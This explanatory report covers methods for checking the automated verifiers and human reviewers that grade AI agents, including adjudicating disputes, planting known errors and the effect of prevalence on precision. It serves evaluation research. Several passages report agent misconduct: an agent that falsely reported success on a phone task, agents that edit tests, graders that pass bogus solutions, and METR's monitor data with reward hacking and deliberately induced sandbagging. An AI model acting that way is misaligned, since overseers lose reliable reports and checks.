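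*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that takes direct measurements on the phones and computers that agents operate. One phone task called for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two other automated checkers accepted the report, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, VeriCUA could settle 45% of attempts from the screen alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases. In each case, it wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed attempts.

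Running a disputed case requires the original environment, so evaluators should save it. Sun and colleagues saved each phone's state after the attempt and could restore it in about 15 seconds.

Even a careful annotator can miss many errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in image benchmarks, the annotator also judged 30 images with known answers. The annotator decided 29 of them and never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 29% of the wrong labels (about 4 of 14). With so few wrong labels, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 55%. In the earlier example of 10,000 verdicts, a reviewer who missed 29% of wrong verdicts would mark about 57 of the checker's 196 correct flags as false, lowering the checker's measured precision from 28.6% to 20.3%.

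Experts have the same trouble when the work is long. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written research reports in their fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. At least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes must have come from accepting planted errors.

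### What agreement between annotators measures

When two people label the same cases independently, their agreement gives some idea of how clear the question is. Raw agreement can look impressive just because both people give the same common answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, two blinded annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 comparisons. Their kappa was 0.658, which implies chance agreement of about 36%.

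Kappa depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose two reviewers label 100 verdicts. Both say "correct" on 94 and "wrong" on 2, and they split on the other 4, with each reviewer rejecting 2 that the other accepts. They agree on 96%, but chance would give 92.3%, so kappa is only 0.48. If they had instead agreed on 48 correct and 48 wrong verdicts, the same 96% would give a kappa of 0.92. Conventional descriptions of kappa, such as "almost perfect" for values above 0.8, mean little without the prevalence. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims in peer reviews, applies that description to a kappa of 0.87 between its automated labels and a human consensus. The labels matched on 271 of 300 claims, which is easier to interpret.

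The pass and the reference can also agree on most cases and both be wrong on some of them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect existing test agree on 211 of them, and both are wrong on 7 of those 211.

The same caution applies to the common claim that a checker agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for its Universal Verifier. On whether web agents had achieved the user's goal, the verifier's kappa with human labels was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. This is good evidence that the checker could stand in for another annotator, but that annotator would have the same blind spots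 as the others.

### Finding out why people disagree

A majority vote produces a label but doesn't explain why the annotators disagreed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on factual errors in medical answers, suggests that an annotator may be missing information, labelling incorrectly, or disagreeing with the others about the right label. An adjudicator can find out which by reviewing the disputed case and the annotators' comments.

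Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether the pass or the reference is right. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two annotators classified the errors in 178 peer-review comments that experts had judged incorrect. They gave different labels to 38 comments, and 21 of those disagreements involved the option "unclear". Without that option, the labels would not have shown this uncertainty.

Both sides of a dispute can be wrong, too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity questions on which language models tended to contradict the published answer. An automated verifier looked up evidence for 998 of these questions. It judged the published answer right in 653 cases and wrong in 238, found both answers wrong in 16, and was uncertain about 91. Two people then reviewed 50 of the verifier's decisions and, after adjudication, confirmed 46. Of the other four, two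 were mistakes and two could not be settled from the cited evidence.

### Whether reviewers should see the checker's answer

Dubois and colleagues advise hiding both the scanner's output and the expected result from raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows why with an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective material. People who saw a language model's suggestions chose labels closer to those suggestions. The model's F1 score for some categories was as much as 0.56 higher when the researchers scored it against these labels instead of labels from unaided people.

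The checker's reasoning can also help a reviewer notice a failure they missed. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 web-agent attempts twice, before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, and kappa between their labels and the checker's rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had initially missed, but annotators who deferred to a strict checker would have produced the same pattern.

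Cases with known answers can separate the two explanations. When Huang and colleagues showed their experts an AI agent's verdicts and evidence, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% in the first round, then to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. By the study's breakdown of these changes, experts corrected a mistake thanks to the agent on 22.4% of claims and abandoned a right answer for the agent's wrong one on 2.8%. The 2.8% is small partly because the agent rarely contradicted a correct expert. When it did, the expert adopted its wrong answer about one time in six.

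It makes sense to collect a blind label first, then show the reviewer the checker's evidence and record any change separately. The blind label is the one to use for scoring the checker, though the revised label may be more accurate for correcting the evaluation.

### When the official evaluator is wrong

Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and scored it against the benchmark's official evaluator. The official evaluator passed 160 of 361 attempts (44.3%) and failed the other 201. VeriCUA judged 28 of those 201 to be successes, so its published false-positive rate was 13.9%. But the official evaluator had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28.

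In that paper, "positive" means "judged successful". With VeriCUA as a verification pass over the 201 failure verdicts, the paper's false positives are therefore false flags. Correcting the 18 labels gives:

| VeriCUA as a pass over 201 failure verdicts | Official labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct failure verdicts | 201 | 183 |
| False flags | 28 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 0 | 18 |
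| False-positive rate | 13.9% | 5.5% |
| Precision | 0% | 64% |

The official labels make every flag false by definition, because they are the verdicts under review, so no pass could look useful when judged against them. The corrected rate also falls outside the original rate's 95% interval (9.8% to 19.4%), so label errors mattered more here than sampling error. The agent's success rate would rise from 44.3% to 49.3%.

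Sun and colleagues say the figure of 18 is approximate and do not explain how they judged those attempts. If only 9 of those judgments were correct, the false-positive rate would be 19 of 192, or 9.9%. A separate audit in the same paper shows how much such judgments can vary. VeriCUA disagreed with the benchmark's label on 81 of 814 recorded attempts. A model from a different family re-judged these 81 using the task, the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, without seeing VeriCUA's verdict or the benchmark's label. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and left 10 undecided. A second model decided 51 cases and agreed with VeriCUA on 34 of them. Both were language models, so they may make some of the same mistakes as VeriCUA.

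Human labels can have similar problems. AgentRewardBench is a collection of web-agent attempts with expert labels. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the collection's annotators had marked successful and rejected 8. In one of these, the agent was asked to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile screenshot. The resulting 27% is the share of sampled success labels that are wrong, with an interval of 14% to 44%, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false-positive rate.

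### METR's study of software maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether software maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A patch is a proposed change to a program's code, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that these projects had merged.

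METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from, although they could sometimes have guessed. The maintainers had no working test system, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more lenient. They often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that the order of the patches affected their decisions.

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). Using one maintainer's decision as the reference label would therefore have marked 15 patches that real projects had merged as unacceptable. Many of these rejections probably concerned finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so we can't tell from the study how often two maintainers would have agreed.

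To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The tests' pass rates needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. On average, the merge rate was 35 percentage points below the pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

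The division relies on two assumptions, which are easier to see in a formula. Let *g* be the share of AI patches that are good enough to merge, *a* the chance that a maintainer accepts a good one, and *b* the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The observed acceptance rate *m* is then:

m = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Solving for the share of good patches gives:

g = (m − b) ÷ (a − b)

METR's calculation sets *a* to 68% and *b* to zero. With an observed acceptance rate of 34%, other values would give:

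| Good AI patches accepted (a) | Bad AI patches accepted (b) | Estimated share of good patches (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 50% |
| 54% | 0% | 63% |
| 80% | 0% | 43% |
| 68% | 10% | 41% |
| 68% | 18% | 32% |

The values of 54% and 80% are the ends of the 95% interval for 32 of 47, and METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Maintainers may also accept good AI patches at a different rate from human ones. They might recognise a human patch from their project's history, or spot AI-written code by its style and judge it more harshly. Either would push *a* below 68% for AI patches and make METR's adjusted rates too low. But some old human patches may fall short of current standards in ways that good AI patches do not, which would make the adjusted rates too high.

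The 31 patches that failed the tests give a little evidence about *b*. METR included them to check another assumption, that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and METR found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If that patch was actually bad and the maintainer was wrong to accept it, *b* would be about 4%, and the adjusted rate in the example would fall from 50% to 47%.

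One case in 27 is compatible with rates from about 1% to 18%, and the patches were not a random sample. They had also failed tests, so their faults may have been easier to spot than those of bad patches that pass. Maintainers could accept bad patches more often when the patches pass the tests, but the study can't measure this because it has no known examples.

The maintainers also judged patches by a different standard from the tests. They rejected some patches because the code did not work or broke something else, and others because it was badly written. An evaluator whose verdict means "the bug is fixed" should count only the first kind of rejection as evidence of a wrong verdict. The choice of standard has a large effect on the results. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes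 when graded by the maintainers.

### A procedure for disputes

1. Write down what the verdict is supposed to mean, including whether poor style or unrequested side effects count as failure.
2. Mix the disputed verdicts with a random sample of verdicts on which the checker and the reference agree. Shuffle them, and hide the checker's answer, the existing label and which cases are in dispute.
3. Give two reviewers the task and the full record of the attempt, along with the saved environment if there is one. Have them label each verdict separately as correct, wrong or unsure.
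4. Ask an adjudicator to resolve any split from the evidence and to record its cause, such as a checker error, a label error, an ambiguous task or several valid answers.
5. Show the reviewers the checker's reasoning, and store any changes as a second set of labels.
6. Calculate the error rates twice, counting the unsure cases first as correct verdicts and then as wrong ones. FDA suggests a similar treatment of unclear test results, because discarding them is likely to bias the estimates.

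People who review disagreements often don't check a sample of agreements as well. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers re-examined all 84 cases in which an automated evaluator and a human labeller had disagreed about whether a model's response counted as a successful jailbreak. The reviewers worked blind, seeing only the request and the response. They changed 18 of the human labels, which cut the evaluator's apparent errors from 84 to 66, and the published error rates used the new labels. Nobody re-examined the cases in which the evaluator and the labeller had agreed, so the review could not uncover any mistakes they shared.

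Relabelling only the disputed cases can only improve the checker's results, because it can turn apparent errors into agreements but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disputes by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement.

In FDA's example of 220 patients, the two tests disagree on 9, and a perfect third test shows that the new test is right about 8 of them. If researchers correct only those labels, the new test appears to miss 1 of 46 patients with the condition, or 2.2%. It actually misses 7 of 51, or 13.7%. Both tests wrongly clear the other six patients, who are not retested because the tests agree.

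*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that statisticians typically advise against this practice because of the bias. Researchers can still examine disputes to learn what went wrong, as long as they leave the original scores alone. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on all 86 disputed results. It matched the new test in 55 cases, but they did not reclassify any results. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a checker that compares models' answers with reference answers. The researchers sorted 80 disagreements by cause, but they also kept the benchmarks' original labels for the published scores.

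Rechecking some agreements makes it possible to estimate corrected error rates, using the weights from the previous section. In the OSWorld example, VeriCUA left 173 failure verdicts unflagged, and the corrected false-positive rate of 5.5% was calculated as if all of them were right. Suppose a random sample suggested that 9 of the 173 attempts had really succeeded. The false-positive rate would rise only to 5.7%, but VeriCUA would have missed 9 of 27 wrong verdicts, a miss rate of 33% instead of the zero found by correcting only the disputes.

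Shared mistakes can be common when the material is hard. In the breakdown by Huang and colleagues, the expert and the agent were both right or both wrong on 56% of the hidden claims, and both were wrong in a fifth of those cases.

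## Testing the pass on planted errors and known-correct verdicts

Control cases avoid the problem of shared mistakes because the evaluator knows the right answer before the checker runs. They also make up for the shortage of wrong verdicts. If the evaluator plants 60 errors and the checker catches them all, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate. Getting the same bound without planted errors would take about 2,700 rechecked verdicts in the example of 10,000. However, the bound from planted errors only covers errors like them.

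### Building a pair of cases

The evaluator starts with a verdict known to be correct, such as "solved" for an attempt that fixed a bug. They copy the attempt and introduce one error that makes the verdict wrong, for example by deleting a line of the fix. They record what they changed and why the verdict no longer holds. The copy keeps the verdict "solved", so the checker should flag that verdict. The unchanged original is the clean twin, and the checker should uphold its verdict.

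Relabeling a successful attempt as "failed" is quicker but often makes the error too obvious. The log would show every test passing, so the checker could spot the contradiction without understanding the task.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to build such cases. Veritas is a system that writes graders for agent tasks, and the researchers needed attempts known to be correct or incorrect to test graders. Where a benchmark provides a reference solution as a list of actions, they remove one step or slightly change one value to produce a near-miss, which the grader should reject. They also add a harmless action, such as a database query that changes nothing, to produce an equivalent, which the grader should accept. Equivalents are worth including alongside clean twins because they catch a checker that rejects any departure from the reference solution.

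A deliberate change doesn't always break the solution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of reference solutions by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files. The benchmark's tests accepted 44 of them. On review, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed nothing that mattered, and the other 10 had real errors that the tests missed. Someone who assumed that all 133 were wrong would have mislabelled 26% of them and counted a checker's correct decisions on those 34 as misses.

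Writing errors by hand is slow, so some researchers have language models do it. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert errors that invalidate key claims in peer-reviewed papers, producing a benchmark of 713 paper-error pairs. The evaluator still has to confirm that each insertion is an error.

The checker should receive the control cases mixed in with ordinary ones, and each twin in a separate session, since comparing the two would reveal the edit. File names can also give the answer away. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, tested automated auditors on folders of AI-written research after removing earlier audits and notes on the experimental conditions. The folders had identifiers such as "H07_DEF_05a_TwinMock", which would reveal the defective folders to any auditor that saw them. One auditor approved a folder marked "DEF" in all six of its runs, so it was probably not relying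 on the names. The evaluator removes the control cases before computing the published score.

### Scoring detections and false flags

The defective copies give the miss rate, and the clean twins give the false-positive rate. Looking at each pair together also helps to show why the checker raised a flag:

| Defective copy | Clean twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Upheld | The checker noticed the planted error |
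| Flagged | Flagged | Something else triggered both flags |
| Upheld | Upheld | The checker missed the error |
| Upheld | Flagged | The checker missed the error and raised a false alarm |

In VeriLoop, rule-based checks blocked a report for a reason other than its incorrect total. The report gave the total as 720.591, but the monthly values added up to 720.587. When the researchers corrected the total, the checks still blocked the report because they could not match 28 other figures to the logs. The rules caught 5 of 7 defective folders if this block counts as a detection, and 4 if it does not.

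Automatic scoring can make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five in each document, and used a program to match reviewers' findings to them. A finding gets 3 points for identifying the right line, up to 4 for matching keywords and 1 for the right type of error, and it needs only 2 points to count as a detection. A finding that identifies the right line but describes a different problem therefore gets credit, while one that correctly identifies a defect already in the document counts as a false positive. As a result, measured recall could be too high and measured precision too low. An evaluator can reduce both problems by reading the checker's explanations, including those for flags on supposedly clean twins.

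A test with only planted errors can make a very strict checker look excellent. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the graders that Veritas wrote rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They wrongly rejected most of the other reference solutions and gave no verdict on a few, which Zhang and colleagues also counted as errors.

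### Recall of 99%, and precision from another model

Economists at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 papers estimating the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, then needed a way to check them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a catalogue of errors in such research, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and a benchmark that measures how often an automated verifier detects them. These verifiers check papers rather than evaluation verdicts, but the same questions about planted errors apply.

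The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 paper, had a recall of around 30% on the benchmark. By February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 over a year.

The 99% comes from papers with a single error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and their tests with two errors per paper do not yet cover all the newest models. Most papers may well contain several errors. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in The Economist, according to which a verifier run on the 1,000 AI-written papers found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842.

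The economists measured precision separately, by having an expert adjudicate the findings of a different model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they selected it. The benchmark's precision figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of Codex 5.6 Sol's flags are false. A checker can raise its recall by flagging more. Codex 5.6 Sol may be better on both measures, or it may have gained some of its recall by reporting more doubtful problems. The count of 842 also depends on precision, because one false flag is enough to put a paper on the list.

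In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) avoided this mismatch. They measured their GPT-5-based checker's recall on 90 injected mistakes, and its precision by having people review 316 of its flags on real papers. Measuring precision on real papers makes sense because precision on control cases depends on how many errors the evaluator chose to plant.

### Confirming a flag by running a counterexample

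An evaluator can test some flags by running code. For example, if the checker flags a "solved" verdict because the patch supposedly crashes on empty input, the evaluator can run the patch on that input. When Zhang and colleagues audited the graders of existing benchmarks, they counted a defect as confirmed only after running an attempt that the real grader scored wrongly.

A language-model agent, which they call the auditor, read the source code of graders and reported suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report, and any doubt counted as refutation. On 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, the reports fared as follows:

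| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| The auditor made the report | 723 |
| The report cited code that exists | 715 |
| The report survived refutation | 158 |
| The researchers ran a counterexample | 70 |
| The result confirmed the defect | 36 |
| The result refuted the defect | 2 |
| The test failed or was inconclusive | 32 |

One confirmed defect was in a grader for a data-processing task. The grader compared five overall counts but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

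Of the 38 reports that survived refutation and gave a clear result when the researchers tested them, 36 were right (95%, with an interval of 83% to 99%). Most inconclusive cases arose because the benchmark's own reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup, so a low score for a counterexample would have been uninformative. The confirmed reports cover 27 of the 82 tasks. Adding the reports that survived refutation but that nobody could confirm by running them raises the count to 62 tasks. Neither count includes defects that the auditor missed.

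The researchers also tested the auditor on two control cases, one grader written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported no defects in the correct grader and found the planted defect in the other. These results rule out an auditor that always reports a defect or never does. They give almost no information about error rates, since one success in one trial is compatible with an error rate as high as 95%.

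The audit also suggests that the clean control was too easy. The auditor reported nothing there but made almost nine reports per task on real graders, and the refuting agent rejected most of them. That agent was strict, so some of the rejected reports may have been right. Still, 83% of them were rejected because the behaviour was intended or the auditor had overstated its severity. A short grader written to be correct may give the auditor few chances to make such mistakes.

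### Freezing the checker before the test

Control cases stop being a fair test once someone has used them to adjust the checker. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used separate cases to develop and test their checker. Agents in these tasks rebuild scientific software from examples of its inputs and outputs, and the checker compares the rebuilt software's outputs with the originals, allowing small numerical differences. The researchers developed the checker on 35,873 test cases and then froze it. For the final test, they built 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, covering all 46 families of software in the dataset.

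The program disagreed with the predefined labels on 9 of the 1,200 cases. People who could not see the program's decisions then labelled 200 of the cases, 100 of which turned out to be valid and 100 invalid.

| Source of labels | Invalid outputs accepted | Valid outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined, 1,200 cases | 3 of 800, or 0.4% (0.1% to 1.1%) | 6 of 400, or 1.5% (0.7% to 3.2%) |
| Human, 200 cases | 2 of 100, or 2% (0.6% to 7.0%) | 2 of 100, or 2% (0.6% to 7.0%) |

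If the program were used to verify successes, accepting an invalid output would be a miss and rejecting a valid one would be a false flag.

The human check gives a miss rate about five times as high as the larger audit's. This could be due to chance, since at the larger audit's rates, a random sample of 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs would contain about two errors on average, and four or more about 12% of the time. Some predefined labels may also have been wrong. The larger audit has narrower intervals, but they are reliable only if the labels, which follow from how the researchers built each case, are correct. The human check tests those labels as well as the program. Both sets of intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the 1,200 cases include about twelve from each task.

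The remaining disagreements were mostly numerical changes near the tolerance limits and 3D shapes that described the same surface with a different mesh. Real agents may produce such borderline outputs more or less often than the audit did. False rejections can also be more common per task than per output, because an agent passes a task only if its program gives the right output on every hidden input. Tasks have 2.8 hidden inputs on average, so if false rejections occurred independently at 1.5% per output, the grader would fail about 4% of correct programs.

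### Tests that need no new human labels

An evaluator can sometimes tell that a checker has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If the checker upholds a verdict on one run and flags it on the next, one of the two decisions is wrong.

*Certifying the Judge* proposes four tests of this kind for language models that judge theorems and specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A specification states what a piece of code must do. The tests adapt easily to a verification pass:

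| Property | Test of a judge | Equivalent for a pass over "solved" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An exact copy of the reference should score as a match | The checker upholds the verdict on the reference solution |
| Bug monotonicity | Injecting a bug should not raise the score | Adding a bug does not remove a flag |
| Specification monotonicity | Removing specifications should not raise the score | Removing a required part of the solution does not remove a flag |
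| Stability | Repeating the judgment or rewording the prompt should not change the score | The checker's decision stays the same |

The researchers combined the four results into an index and used it to rank eight judge configurations. This ranking closely matched the ranking by agreement with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for averaged human labels, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations for the two separate rounds of human labels were 0.91 and 0.74. Specification monotonicity was the best single predictor of agreement with people, followed by bug monotonicity.

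Identity and stability predicted human agreement less well. This is not surprising, because one of the eight configurations was edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance gives identical texts a perfect score and always gives the same score for the same pair of texts, but it doesn't account for what the theorems mean.

With only eight configurations, the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97. The set also included random controls, which any reasonable index should rank near the bottom. The result supports using these tests to choose between judges, which is how the researchers present it, but it doesn't provide a way to convert an index value into a miss rate or a false-positive rate.

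An evaluator can count a checker's errors by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, because any rejection of a rewritten answer is provably wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote mathematical answers this way to test four widely used answer-checking programs on 307,420 verdicts without human adjudication. The method finds only wrongful rejections, so a program that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

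Zhang and colleagues audited the language-model judge for the 500 tasks of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, with both answers it should pass and answers it should fail. The judge's instructions allow numerical answers to be off by up to 5%. On 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed answers that were 6% off. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

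The judge scored each of the 500 tasks twice, with identical input and the temperature set to zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of them. At least one verdict in each of those pairs was wrong, so at least 72 of the 1,000 verdicts (7.2%) were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because a judge can make the same mistake twice.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

VeriLoop allows a small direct comparison. Of its 16 research folders, seven were defective. Two contained mistakes that AI agents had made on their own, and the researchers created the other five by adding a defect to a clean folder.

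| Auditor | Constructed defects caught | Natural defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Codex | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

The constructed defects included a reversed sign and a result typed directly into the code. The natural defect that Sonnet missed was subtler, with a script dividing the number of errors in each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. This made every reported accuracy figure wrong without causing a crash. The rule-based checks missed it too. The one natural defect they blocked was the report with the wrong total, and they blocked it for a different reason.

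Yang and colleagues conclude that constructed defects are easier to catch, which is plausible, but two natural defects are too few to establish it. Catching 5 of 5 constructed defects gives an interval of 57% to 100% for the catch rate, and catching 1 of 2 natural defects gives 9% to 91%. The comparison also depends on how one folder is labeled. The researchers originally classified a third natural folder as defective because its report included a confidence interval that appeared in no log. They later reclassified it as clean because the report explained the calculation and the arithmetic was right. Under the original label, none of the three language models would have caught more than two of the three natural defects, while all of them would still have caught every constructed one.

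Tests on real errors in published papers have given much lower recall than 99%. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a set of 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model tested in 2025 found about 21% of them. Recall on CRED, which covers different fields, was somewhat higher at about that time, around 30%.

More recently, the economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with a known error. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). This result is hard to compare with CRED because Toda tested only four papers, the errors were in theoretical arguments, and the test came before Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. But it is a good reason not to assume that the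 99% applies to every kind of error.

False flags can also be more common on real material. *ProofPatch* (2026) tests a language-model judge that decides whether a formal statement in Lean means the same as the original mathematical statement. All 29 of the judge's flags on synthetic statements were right, but only 40 of its 78 flags (51%) on graduate-level mathematics were. Part of the difference could come from the share of statements in each group that were unfaithful.

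Planted errors can be hard to catch, because the evaluator decides how subtle to make them. On 33 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues found that the official grader always rejected an agent that did nothing, but caught only 53% of near-misses on average. The grader's recall on these tasks would therefore be 100% or 53%, depending on which kind of error the evaluator planted.

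Recall also varies by type of error. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one of two older models caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims planted in manuscripts, but neither model caught a single reversed trend. A combined recall figure therefore depends on the mix of errors. If the evaluator knows the mix among real errors, they can adjust for it:

Expected recall = sum over error types of (share of real errors × recall on planted errors of that type)

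Suppose a checker catches 95% of planted errors where the agent edited the tests and 40% of those where the agent misread the task. If the planted set has equal numbers of each, recall is 67.5%. If real errors are 80% misreadings and 20% test edits, expected recall is 51%. The real proportions should come from a random sample of rechecked verdicts, not from the checker's own flags. The 51% estimate assumes that planted and real errors of the same type are equally hard to catch.

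The false-positive rate is easier to measure on real cases, since most ordinary verdicts are correct. Yang and colleagues froze their rule-based checks and ran them on reports from 21 new research scenarios. The AI agent completed 18 reports, and a manual audit against the benchmark's checklists found all of them clean. The checks wrongly flagged 2 of the 289 numbers they examined, or 0.7%. Those two numbers were in different reports, so the false-positive rate per report was 2 of 18, or 11% (3% to 33%). Six reports contained no numbers precise enough to check, and among the other 12 the rate was 17%.

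Both false flags had simple causes that the researchers had not planned for. One flagged number was the midpoint of two logged values, and the other came from an input file that the checks did not search. The test could not measure recall because none of the 18 reports contained a defect.

An evaluator can make the control set more realistic over time by adding each real error that reviewers confirm, paired with a corrected copy. The evaluator can keep these cases separate from the constructed ones to compare the checker's recall on each group, and rerun both groups whenever the checker changes. Real errors found by random rechecking are the most useful additions because they include ones the checker missed.

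## Keeping false alarms manageable when wrong verdicts are rare

In the example of 10,000 verdicts, only 29% of the checker's flags were right. The same checker could have much higher or lower precision on another evaluation, because precision depends on the share of verdicts that are wrong.

### How prevalence changes precision

Precision follows from the prevalence and the checker's two rates:

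Precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

With recall fixed at 98% and the false-positive rate at 5%, 10,000 verdicts would produce these flags:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.2% | About 20 | 499 | 4% |

On a test set where 20% of verdicts are wrong, one in six of this checker's flags would be false. On an evaluation where 0.2% of verdicts are wrong, it would raise about 25 false flags for every correct one.

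When wrong verdicts are rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps precision much more than raising recall does. At 2% prevalence, perfect recall would add only 4 correct flags and raise precision from 28.6% to 29.0%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 44%.

An evaluator can also start from the precision they need. For 90% precision, the checker can raise one false flag for every nine correct ones, so 196 correct flags leave room for about 22 false ones. There are 9,800 correct verdicts, which means the false-positive rate can be at most 0.22%. In general:

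Highest acceptable false-positive rate = [prevalence × recall × (1 − target precision)] ÷ [(1 − prevalence) × target precision]

By the 3 ÷ n rule, an evaluator would need about 1,350 known-correct verdicts with no flags to show that a checker reaches 90% precision at 2% prevalence. If the checker flagged one of them, the evaluator would need about 2,130. At 0.2% prevalence, the same precision requires a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, and showing that would take almost 14,000 known-correct verdicts with no flags. Harbor's test set has 158 clean attempts, and Aggarwal and Hu had 94 sound problems, so neither could support a claim of 90% precision at 2% prevalence.

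Running the checker only where errors are common also improves precision. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong verdicts fall in a group of 500 attempts with unusually high scores. Prevalence in that group is 20%, so the checker would raise 98 correct flags and 20 false ones. But it would not check the other 100 wrong verdicts, so overall recall would drop to 49%.

### Monitors tested on METR's transcripts

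In 2025, METR was using language models to monitor its evaluations for misbehaviour but had no labelled examples to test them on, so it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which it released that October. METR collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, including 103 natural examples of reward hacking. Staff found these examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then confirmed them by hand.

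METR found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it instructed a model to sabotage tasks or refuse them on a pretext. It then had another model edit mentions of the instructions out of the first model's reasoning. Reviewers also confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were benign.

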